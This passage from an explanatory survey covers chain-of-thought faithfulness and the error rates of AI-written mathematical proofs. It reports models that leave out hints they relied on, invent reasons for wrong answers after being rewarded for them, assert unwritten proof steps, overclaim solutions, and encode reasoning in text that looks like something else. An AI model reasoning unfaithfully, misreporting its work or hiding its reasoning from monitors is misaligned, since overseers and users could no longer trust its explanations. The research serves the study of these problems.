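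Researchers can also insert text into the chain of thought and check whether the model discloses its influence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting a line that tells the model to leave Einstein out of its answer and gives a reason, such as that pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. The paper reports that reasoning traces affect the models' answers, but the models don't disclose this.

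### A hint experiment from prompt to score

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Here is how the experiment would handle an invented question, "Which planet has the shortest day?", with the options (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mars and (D) Venus:

1. The model answers the plain question. It picks B, which is correct.
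2. The researcher chooses one of the wrong options at random, say C, and puts a hint before the question. The hint might be that a Stanford professor of astronomy believes the answer is C.
3. The model answers again. If it picks anything other than C, the hint has not had its intended effect and the trial is left out of the score. If it switches to C, the hint counts as having influenced the answer.
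4. A second model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it relies on the hint. "The professor is an expert, so C is probably right" passes. A paragraph about the rotation of Mars that never mentions the professor fails.

The score is

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

If the hint changes 30 of 100 answers and the chain of thought acknowledges it in 18 of those 30, the rate is 60%. Young set the models to always choose the most probable token, which makes it less likely that an answer changed by chance.

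A hint's influence on a model's answer is easier to see when all the hints are wrong. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which covers medical questions, also includes hints that point to the right option. A model may have chosen that option without the hint, so the paper counts changed answers separately from answers that match the hint.

### How often models mention the hints they use

The best-known results come from a 2025 Anthropic study that put hints about the answer in the prompt. Some hints were neutral, such as a professor's opinion or false "metadata" containing an answer. Others presented the answer as information the model had obtained through unauthorized access to the system. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included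 unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models were not leaving out the hints to be brief. Anthropic also trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping it would rely more on its written steps and report them more faithfully. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

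In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases. In most test settings, they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and they often made up reasons why the wrong answer was right.

Young's rates are much higher. They range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the rate across all influenced answers is 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

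The scoring method alone can change the results substantially. Young also scored the answers with a search for telltale phrases, followed by a panel of three models for unclear cases. This raised the overall rate to 82.6%. The rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, probably because a chain of thought can mention the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for the answer.

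Models also acknowledged some types of hint more often than others. With the stricter judge, they acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints presented as coming from unauthorized access, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. The number of parameters a model uses for each token had almost no relation to its score.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on questions that contained hints. With an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials, but this figure includes trials in which the model did not follow it. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for "gross domestic product" and did not mention a tag marking another option as verified. The tag had no visible effect on the answer, so the omission does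 not show that the explanation was unfaithful.

When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes in 99.4% of trials. This is weak evidence for Mehta's conclusion that the models deliberately left the hints out, because the question itself suggested that there had been a hint. In another test, when Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that had none, they still reported one 68.2% of the time.

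| Study | Models | Hints mentioned | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 | 25%, 39% | Answers the hint influenced |
| Young | 12 open-weight reasoning models | 40–90% | Answers the hint influenced |
| Mehta | 11 models, including GPT-5.2 | 2–57% | All answers |

None of the three studies includes a model from late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. The rates vary so much between models and kinds of hint that they are a poor guide to what newer models do.

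### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

People rarely put false answer keys in their questions, so hint experiments may be weak evidence about ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that differ only in the order of the things compared, and had each model answer every question ten times.

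One pair of questions is whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, so the answers are no and yes. In a longer run of 200 answers to each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first 99% of the time and no to the second 63% of the time. For the first question, its written reasoning was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. For the second, it was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. If the model had been following that rule, it would have applied it to the first question as well.

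Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no on the whole group of similar questions.
- The errors on the pair went in the same direction as that leaning.

These are some of the results:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
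| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

Claude did slightly worse when its limit for reasoning was larger. It replied less often that it lacked the information to answer, and sometimes wrote a longer chain of thought in which it invented a reason to answer yes or no.

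An earlier version of the study reported rates of 3.2–19.6%, which fell after the researchers removed additional ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. The best models' rates are lower than that, so some of the pairs counted as unfaithful for those models may instead be ambiguous.

The contradictions could also arise because changing the order of the words changes which facts the model recalls. The written reasoning may then still be how the model reached each answer. This explanation fits the roughly half of unfaithful pairs in which the model gave inconsistent facts but did not switch arguments, but not the roughly 18% in which it switched arguments while keeping the same facts.

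Some evidence also comes from a model's internal activity. Arcuschin and colleagues measured this activity in Llama 3.3 70B before it began to reason, and used it to predict about two-thirds of the variation in how strongly the model leaned towards yes on different types of question. The leaning was therefore partly present before the model wrote any steps, but this does not prove that the leaning caused the answers. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes a similar method for questions with hints, using the model's internal activity both before and after the chain of thought.

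### Illogical shortcuts to right answers

Arcuschin and colleagues also gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students, and searched the solutions that reached correct answers for clearly illogical steps.

One problem is to find the positive whole numbers *n* for which the equation 2*a*^*n* + 3*b*^*n* = 4*c*^*n* has a solution in positive whole numbers. Only *n* = 1 works, for example with *a* = 3, *b* = 2 and *c* = 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried a single set of values for *n* = 2, which did not work. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards, though it had written no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid.

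The model may have remembered the answer, guessed it, or worked it out in a way it did not write down. In each case, the text is a false account of how the model ruled out the larger values of *n*.

Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model with an ordinary model from each of three developers. The reasoning model took such shortcuts less often in all three pairs. The researchers expect the shortcuts to continue unless training methods change, because training like DeepSeek-R1's does not score whether the steps are valid.

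### Models trained on meaningless steps

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model whose answers improve with written steps uses those steps as a person would. They used mazes, where a program can check every step.

They trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. One model saw 500,000 mazes with their solutions and nothing in between. Another also saw a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored each maze. A third saw the same records, but the researchers had shuffled them so that each maze came with the search of a different maze. All three then had to solve 1,000 new mazes of the same type:

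| Text between the maze and the solution in training | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| Search of the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Search of a different maze | 83.3% | 0% |

The model trained on the wrong searches did slightly better than the one trained on the right ones, although none of the searches it wrote was valid for the maze it was solving. On another type of maze, its lead was much larger, at 89.1% to 56.2%.

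Further training with reinforcement learning improved the solutions but did not reliably improve the steps. A model trained on correct searches of the second type of maze went from solving 56.2% of mazes to solving 89.1%, but the share of its solutions with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The experiment shows that writing intermediate text can help a model even when the text has nothing to do with the problem. Improved accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model follows the steps a reader sees. It isn't clear how the irrelevant text helps. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistent text matters more than correct text, because a model trained on a mixture of right and wrong searches did worse than one trained on either kind alone. Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots barely helped, but they only put examples in a prompt, whereas the models in this experiment trained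 on hundreds of thousands of mazes.

These results do not show that the chains of thought of large models are meaningless. The researchers deliberately taught a small model to write irrelevant text. The model trained on correct searches wrote a valid search for almost every maze it solved when the mazes resembled those in its training. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, it did so for about half of the mazes it solved. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters and got largely similar results, but again only on mazes.

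### When the model needs to write the steps down

The best reason to believe that a chain of thought contributes to the answer is that some problems need more sequential steps than a model can perform without writing. To produce one token, a model passes information through a fixed number of layers, each using the results of the layers below it. This limits how many calculations it can do in sequence before it writes something. When it writes an intermediate result, it can read that result back in at the first layer and continue from there.

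Suppose a model must square a number, add 1, and keep the remainder after division by a fixed large prime, then repeat these steps on each result for 1,000 rounds in all. Each round needs the previous round's result, and there is no known general shortcut. If the model has 100 layers and each could complete one round, it could complete at most 100 rounds before writing a token. To finish the task, it has to pass intermediate results through the text. Writing a row of dots instead would let it do more calculations in parallel, but not more rounds in sequence, because the dots don't carry results forward.

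When a model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, the written text must be part of how it reaches a correct answer, unless it has memorized the answer. But it can answer a multiple-choice question that includes a hint by copying the hinted letter, without any intermediate steps. Anthropic acknowledges that its tasks did not require a chain of thought, and that models may be unable to hide their reasoning on harder ones. The low rates at which models mentioned the hints in these experiments may therefore not carry over to long calculations.

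The argument has a limit, because text can carry results without being readable. Young cites a 2023 paper by Roger and Greenblatt which showed that models can encode reasoning in text that looks like something else. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly argues that the tokens are an important part of the process that leads to the answer, but do not faithfully explain the computation, even though people can sometimes read them as logical steps. In the example above, a list of remainders would show which numbers the model passed forward, but not how it calculated each one.

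### Whether leaving out a hint makes the reasoning false

A chain of thought can describe a calculation that the model carried out and still leave out a hint about the answer. Suppose a colleague tells a student that the answer to an exercise is 12, and the student works through it, gets 12, and hands in the working without mentioning the colleague. The working is accurate, but it omits the reason the student trusted the result.

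This defence works less well when the hint is wrong, because no sound argument leads to a wrong answer. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer, with a hint that points to "fish". A model that follows the hint may write a long argument that fish increases the risk. That argument is bad, and it also leaves out the hint that influenced the answer. A reader who knows the subject could notice the bad reasoning without knowing about the hint.

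Barez and colleagues set a higher standard for faithful explanations in their position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. An explanation must disclose every relevant cause of the answer, so one that omits an influential hint is unfaithful even if everything in it is true. Its steps must also be correct, which makes this use of "faithful" narrower than the usual one. The definition does not require the text to match the computation step for step.

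In a study by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a more exact calculation. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. The model gave this explanation after the answer, so it is not a chain of thought, but it shows that a model's account of its own method can be plausible and wrong.

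Barez and colleagues focus mainly on how people use chains of thought. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on the subject treated them as a way to interpret a model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. They recommend that people continue using chains of thought to communicate but not rely on them alone to explain a decision. They also call for tests that change the model's input or internal activity and measure the effect on the answer.

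The two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests. Arcuschin and colleagues believe that most of the responses they studied were faithful and that chains of thought are still useful for monitoring models. They think the text is better for finding reasons to reject an answer than for certifying that it is right. A visible error is a reason for doubt whether or not that step affected the answer, but an argument with no visible errors may still leave out what actually led the model to its answer.

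### Summaries in place of the raw text

Many products show users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the raw text. Arcuschin and colleagues left OpenAI's reasoning models out of their study because the company does not publish the models' raw reasoning. For the same reason, Mehta's rate of 2% for GPT-5.2 may describe the text users see rather than the model's hidden reasoning.

Young searched for words related to the hints in both the chain of thought and the final answer. On average, they appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. This simple search also counted passing mentions, but it suggests that someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. A summary of the chain of thought could also leave out the hint, in which case even a faithful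 chain of thought would be of little help to someone who reads only the summary.

### Faithful but wrong, unfaithful but right

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24. It writes that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, then adds them to get 398. The second product should be 68, so the correct answer is 408. A researcher changes 58 to 68 in the text and has the model continue from there, and the model now answers 408. This shows that the answer depended on the written product, as it appeared to, so the original reasoning was faithful in this respect even though the answer was wrong.

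Barez and colleagues describe the opposite case. A model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the longest side is 16 cm, then uses the correct length of 13 cm in the next step without mentioning the change, and gets the correct perimeter of 30 cm. Using 16 cm would have given 33 cm. The model must have got the 13 from a calculation or a memory that does not appear in the text.

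## How often convincing reasoning ends in a wrong conclusion

A chain of thought can help a reader judge whether an answer is right, even if the model reached that answer some other way. Convincing steps are useful evidence if they accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. This differs from the better-known claim that models get more answers right when they write steps.

Step-by-step reasoning does make models more accurate at mathematics. When Wei and colleagues had Google's PaLM model write out steps for school-level word problems, the share it solved rose from 18% to 57%. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models, and found large gains in mathematics and logic but much smaller ones in other subjects.

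PaLM wrote steps for all the problems, including the 43% it got wrong. A reader who knows only that an answer came with steps should give it a 57% chance of being right. To judge an answer more accurately, the reader has to notice something about the steps that is more common when the answer is right.

### How errors add up over many steps

If each step of an argument is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps are right with probability *p*^*n*. The chance of an argument with no errors is then:

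| Steps | 99% right per step | 99.9% right per step | 99.99% right per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

A reader who checks only some of the steps in an argument can easily miss an error. If one of 100 steps is wrong and the reader carefully checks ten at random, there is a 90% chance that those ten don't include the wrong one.

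In 2023 talks, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula to argue that models that generate text one token at a time can't be reliable over long answers. The formula is correct, but its assumptions often don't hold.

The share of arguments that contain an error depends on whether errors are independent. Suppose a model writes 1,000 arguments of 100 steps each, and 1% of the steps, 1,000 in total, are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 37% of the arguments have no errors. If the errors come ten to an argument, because one misunderstanding spoils several later steps, only 100 arguments contain errors and 90% have none.

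The formula also leaves out corrections. If a model finds and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of an error-free 100-step argument rises from 37% to 90%. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Rethlas, a system in which one agent writes a proof and another checks it. On a problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro wrote a wrong proof on its own, while Rethlas, running on GPT-5.5, produced a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu works on such systems and selected the example, so it shows that correction can work but not how often it does.

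Finally, reasoning with a wrong step can still reach a correct conclusion. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts confirmed 26 errors in geometric proofs by Anthropic's Opus model. The model was then given a summary of each error to avoid and tried again, and all 26 new proofs passed. The propositions were true, even though the first proofs were wrong.

Even so, the formula gives reason to be cautious about very long proofs. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of another Millennium Prize problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, the proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. If such a proof had ten steps per page and each step were 99.9% reliable, it would contain about 11 errors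 on average, and the chance that it had no errors would be about one in 100,000. Someone would have to find those errors, though they might all be repairable, like the ones Axiom reported finding in published papers.

### Grading the proof as well as the answer

Most tests of mathematical reasoning score only the final answer. Suppose the problem is to find the sum of the first 50 odd numbers. A model's solution lists 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3², then gives the answer as 50² = 2,500. This answer is right, so it gets full marks, but a person grading the solution as a proof would give it few because three examples don't prove the pattern.

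*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference. The researchers gave language models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the competition, before the solutions could enter any training data, and had experts grade the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about a quarter of the points, and every other model got less than 5%. Some of these models did very well on competitions that require only a numerical answer. A common fault was generalizing from a few small cases, as in the example above. The models also usually claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants tend to know when they haven't.

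Scores rose quickly. In July 2025, four months after that olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 35 of 42 points, the same score as Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think. Liu notes that the IMO certified Google's result, while former medallists graded OpenAI's. The low scores in *Proof or Bluff?* are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, but they show how far apart the two kinds of score can be.

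The gap between right answers and valid proofs also depends on the model. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck et al., 2025) contains human grades for more than 5,000 machine-written proofs. Some models' scores fell much more than others' when graders required a valid proof as well as a right answer. Ranking models by final answers can therefore put them in the wrong order for someone who needs valid arguments.

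Published successes in other sciences are harder to interpret. OpenAI describes a physics collaboration in which GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for the behaviour of gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. An internal model then proved the formula, and the human researchers verified it. This shows that a model can contribute a correct result, but calculating an error rate would require counting the equally plausible formulas that turned out to be wrong. The manual check of lymphoma guidelines counted errors, but only in reported facts, and a chain of inferences can fail in other ways.

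### First Proof

Research problems are a harder test than competition problems because there may be no published solution to compare with. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten problems from their current research in a challenge called First Proof. They had already solved all ten, though at least two had been open for years.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that an internal model tried all ten problems. OpenAI posted the results on 14 February, and six days later it judged that at least five proofs, for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had also believed the proof for problem 2, but concluded it was wrong after the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. Several other attempts were still under review.

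One of the six proofs that OpenAI trusted was wrong, assuming the other five are correct. Six proofs are far too few to estimate the underlying error rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to 64%.

The attempts weren't a controlled test either, as OpenAI acknowledges. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, or asked it to expand a proof after experts had commented. They also had the model exchange messages with ChatGPT to check and format the proofs. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. This helps if people can recognize the correct proof, but it also favours wrong proofs that look right.

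Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia did about as well. According to Liu, a majority of the assessors accepted six of its ten solutions.

### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. One manuscript is a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

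OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 math problems. The average result used as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, considers that claim unverified until other people can use the model.

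In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi quotes part of the prompt. It told the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open. Like a test that gives no credit for abstaining, such an instruction encourages a model to present a proof even when it hasn't found a valid one.

The number of attempts matters because each failed attempt is a chance to produce a convincing wrong proof. Suppose, for illustration, that the model correctly solved 350 of the 4,000 problems. If it wrote convincing wrong proofs for 5% of the other 3,650, it would produce about 180 of them, and a third of all its convincing proofs would be wrong. If it did so for only 0.5%, it would produce about 18, or 5% of the total. The same model's convincing proofs could be more reliable on problems it usually solves, because fewer of its attempts would fail.

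IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts are the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. The company hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve or how many wrong proofs it discarded, so readers can't work out the real figures. Leech and colleagues compare the 372 of 4,000, about 9%, with the 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

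#### The withdrawals

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts it had released less than 24 hours earlier. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them. The other two used a construction that depended on that argument.

Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says, citing OpenAI, that an internal audit found it. An article by Infobae, an Argentine news site, says, citing Scientific American, that outside experts did. The difference matters because if OpenAI found the error within a day, it could have caught it before publication, whereas discovery by outsiders would show that OpenAI's own checks had missed it.

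OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some changes repaired proofs or corrected statements. Others clarified hypotheses and dependencies, and one updated an obsolete citation, so probably not all 14 manuscripts contained a wrong proof.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised that one error had spread to three manuscripts, and that he expects people to find more. Other results in the release have similar dependencies. One manuscript addresses whether an algorithm can determine if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new manuscripts, which no one had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about them on 10 October. If each of the three papers had an independent 90% chance of being correct, the whole argument would have a 73% chance of being sound.

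#### How many results Lean had checked

OpenAI published Lean proofs for all ten results it announced in August, but for fewer than half of its October results. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports the repository's figure that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization, which corresponds to 300 of the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts by problem and gives 127 of 372, or 34%.

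According to thezvi, the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group that had no Lean proofs. This is very weak evidence that Lean made a difference, because all three withdrawals came from one sign error, and an error placed at random among the 722 manuscripts would have landed in one without a Lean proof 58% of the time.

The two groups also differed from the start, because OpenAI chose which results to formalize. It may have preferred important results, or those that Mathlib's existing definitions can express. A proof with a serious gap is hard to formalize, so it tends to stay in the unchecked group. A model may also repair a small error while translating a proof into Lean, as Astra did in the experiment by Bastounis and colleagues, and then nobody counts the error. *Studying proof data with proof theory* describes a related problem in its collection of Lean proofs, which favours shorter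 proofs because longer ones are more likely to break.

Lean's kernel rejects invalid steps, which is the better reason to trust the formalized results. But on 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements match the original problems.

#### How many errors remain

Three of 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, a rate of 0.4%, but this counts only the errors that someone had found by 7 October. Thezvi argues that the true error rate must be fairly low, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few had. This argument is stronger for famous results, which many experts will read, than for obscure ones.

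The manuscripts are also hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of the writer tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard went through 30 number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. The critical blog post *Slopocalypse* relays social media reports that some of the proofs were wrong, but gives no count.

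Liu reports that OSVerify, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to look for errors in proofs, checked 11 of the manuscripts and found mistakes in all of them, many more than the withdrawals suggest. However, Liu helped build OSVerify, and 11 papers are a small sample. A proof can also contain a mistake and still reach a correct conclusion. Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the proofs will probably turn out to be correct or repairable, but that some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs without Lean verification.

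A repairable mistake in a proof does little harm to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it can matter as much as a wrong conclusion to a reader who wants to use one of the proof's lemmas or methods.

### Length, confidence and agreement

Most readers can't grade a proof themselves, and may look for simpler signs that an answer is right.

A longer argument has more places for an error, even though its detail can make it look careful. Models also tend to write more when a problem is hard, so long chains of thought can accompany wrong answers even if the extra length does no harm. A fair test therefore compares several answers to the same question. *Don't Overthink It* (Hassid et al., 2025) did this and found that the shortest chain of thought was up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest. Cutting a particular chain short wouldn't necessarily improve the answer,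 because the model may write more when it is already having difficulty.

Confident wording is also a poor sign that an answer is right, since the models in *Proof or Bluff?* presented their solutions as correct but failed most of the problems. A model can instead give a probability that its answer is right. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are right. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon et al., 2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones in 33 of 36 comparisons.

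Calibration isn't enough to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that gets 70% of its answers right and always states a confidence of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help readers choose which answers to trust. Calibration can also vary by type of question. A model that is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions may still be too confident about a 100-page proof, a task on which it has had far less feedback.

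Asking a second model for its opinion also has problems. When the Information Age writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the October results, the model called at least one of the famous ones "a serious hallucination". It may have been right, or it may simply have judged a solution to such a famous problem implausible.

Agreement among repeated answers is more useful. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang and colleagues (2022) had a model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy on school-level word problems by 17.9 percentage points. There are many ways to get such a problem wrong, so wrong answers are less likely to agree with one another than right ones are.

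The benefit of majority voting depends on how independent the answers are. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority vote of 11 answers is right about 75% of the time. But a model may make the same mistake every time. Suppose that out of 100 questions, it always answers 60 correctly, always gives the same wrong answer to each of another 25, and gives varying answers to the other 15. Its answers are consistent on 85 questions, but wrong on 25 of those, or 29%. Disagreement among the answers is still a clear reason for doubt in this example.

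Different models can also miss the same error. Liu describes a number theory proof that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed over 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify later found one.

For open problems, two models' agreement on the conclusion is weak evidence because there are often only two possible answers, true or false. Their agreement is stronger evidence when they independently find a specific construction that people can check. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Days later Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. By then, nine mathematicians had verified and explained OpenAI's argument, so readers did not have to rely on the models' agreement alone.

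## How well automatic checkers catch errors in ordinary-language reasoning

Most machine-written arguments are not important enough for nine mathematicians to check, but a second model can check them for mistakes. Unlike Lean's kernel, this checker reads ordinary language and can make two kinds of error. Its false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong arguments it accepts, and its false-rejection rate is the share of right arguments it rejects.

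### Kinds of checker

A process reward model takes a question and a step-by-step solution and scores each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people judge individual steps, then trained a model to predict their judgements. Human labels are expensive, so later developers also produced them automatically, by having a model finish the solution from each step and counting how often the final answer was right. Pandit, Xu and colleagues point out in *Hard2Verify* (2025) that these automatic labels measure whether a step could lead to a right answer, not whether the step is correct.

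A proof grader receives a problem, a whole proof and usually a rubric, and writes a critique and a grade. Some graders are general-purpose models given a suitable prompt. Others are trained with reinforcement learning that rewards them for matching the verdicts of human experts. *ProofVerifier* (2026) warns that a garbled critique can still earn this reward if it ends in the right verdict. Its developers therefore used another model to detect garbled text and withheld the reward when it found any.

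A model can also check its own work. It lists the faults it finds in its draft, writes a new version, and repeats this until it finds no more faults or runs out of attempts. Developers can train it to do this by rewarding accurate self-assessment as well as good proofs.

Hybrid systems pass single steps to Lean. Suppose a proof contains the step "since *x*² = 9, *x* = 3". A model translates this into a small theorem with *x*² = 9 as the hypothesis and *x* = 3 as the conclusion, and a prover tries to prove or disprove it. Here the prover can disprove it with *x* = −3. If *x* is known to be positive from earlier in the proof, the translator has to include that too, or the system will reject a correct step. Such a system needs a trained translator and a trained prover, but no graded proofs.

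If the prover finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the step may be wrong, too hard for the prover, or about objects that Mathlib doesn't define. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, favours checking in ordinary language partly because formal checking depends on such libraries. Translation can also hide an error. LeanSide, the tool that translates students' proofs step by step, sometimes corrected a student's mistake. Even if every step passes, the proof may have left out a case.

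### A prover and a checker trained together

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a prover and a checker for competition mathematics in four stages:

1. They collected 17,503 problems and had a model write proofs. Experts graded a sample of these as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed).
2. They trained a checker to write a critique and predict the grade. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the expert's.
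3. The checker could earn the full reward by giving the right grade for an invented fault. They therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported faults were real, and included its judgement in the first checker's reward.
4. They trained the prover to write proofs that the checker graded highly. The prover also had to grade its own proof.

The prover's reward was 0.76 × the checker's grade + 0.24 × the quality of the self-assessment, which encouraged honest self-assessment. A worthless proof that the prover rated as perfect received 0. If the prover identified the fault, it could receive 0.24, and a complete proof that it rated as complete received 1. Without such training, a model that wrote and assessed a proof in one go tended to rate it as correct even when the checker easily found flaws.

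As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot. Shao and colleagues ran the checker many times on each new proof, used the second checker to confirm the errors it reported, and used the results as new training labels. In the last two rounds, this process replaced the human graders entirely.

For the hardest problems, the system kept 64 candidate proofs, wrote 64 critiques of each, and revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks or it reached 16 rounds. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. A fallible checker can therefore guide a prover to correct proofs, at least on competition problems. These scores don't measure how often the checker accepts a wrong proof.

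### Finding wrong steps

ProcessBench, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether a checker can find the first wrong step in a solution. Most of its problems have a single final answer. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 out of 100 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, a similar test with harder problems.

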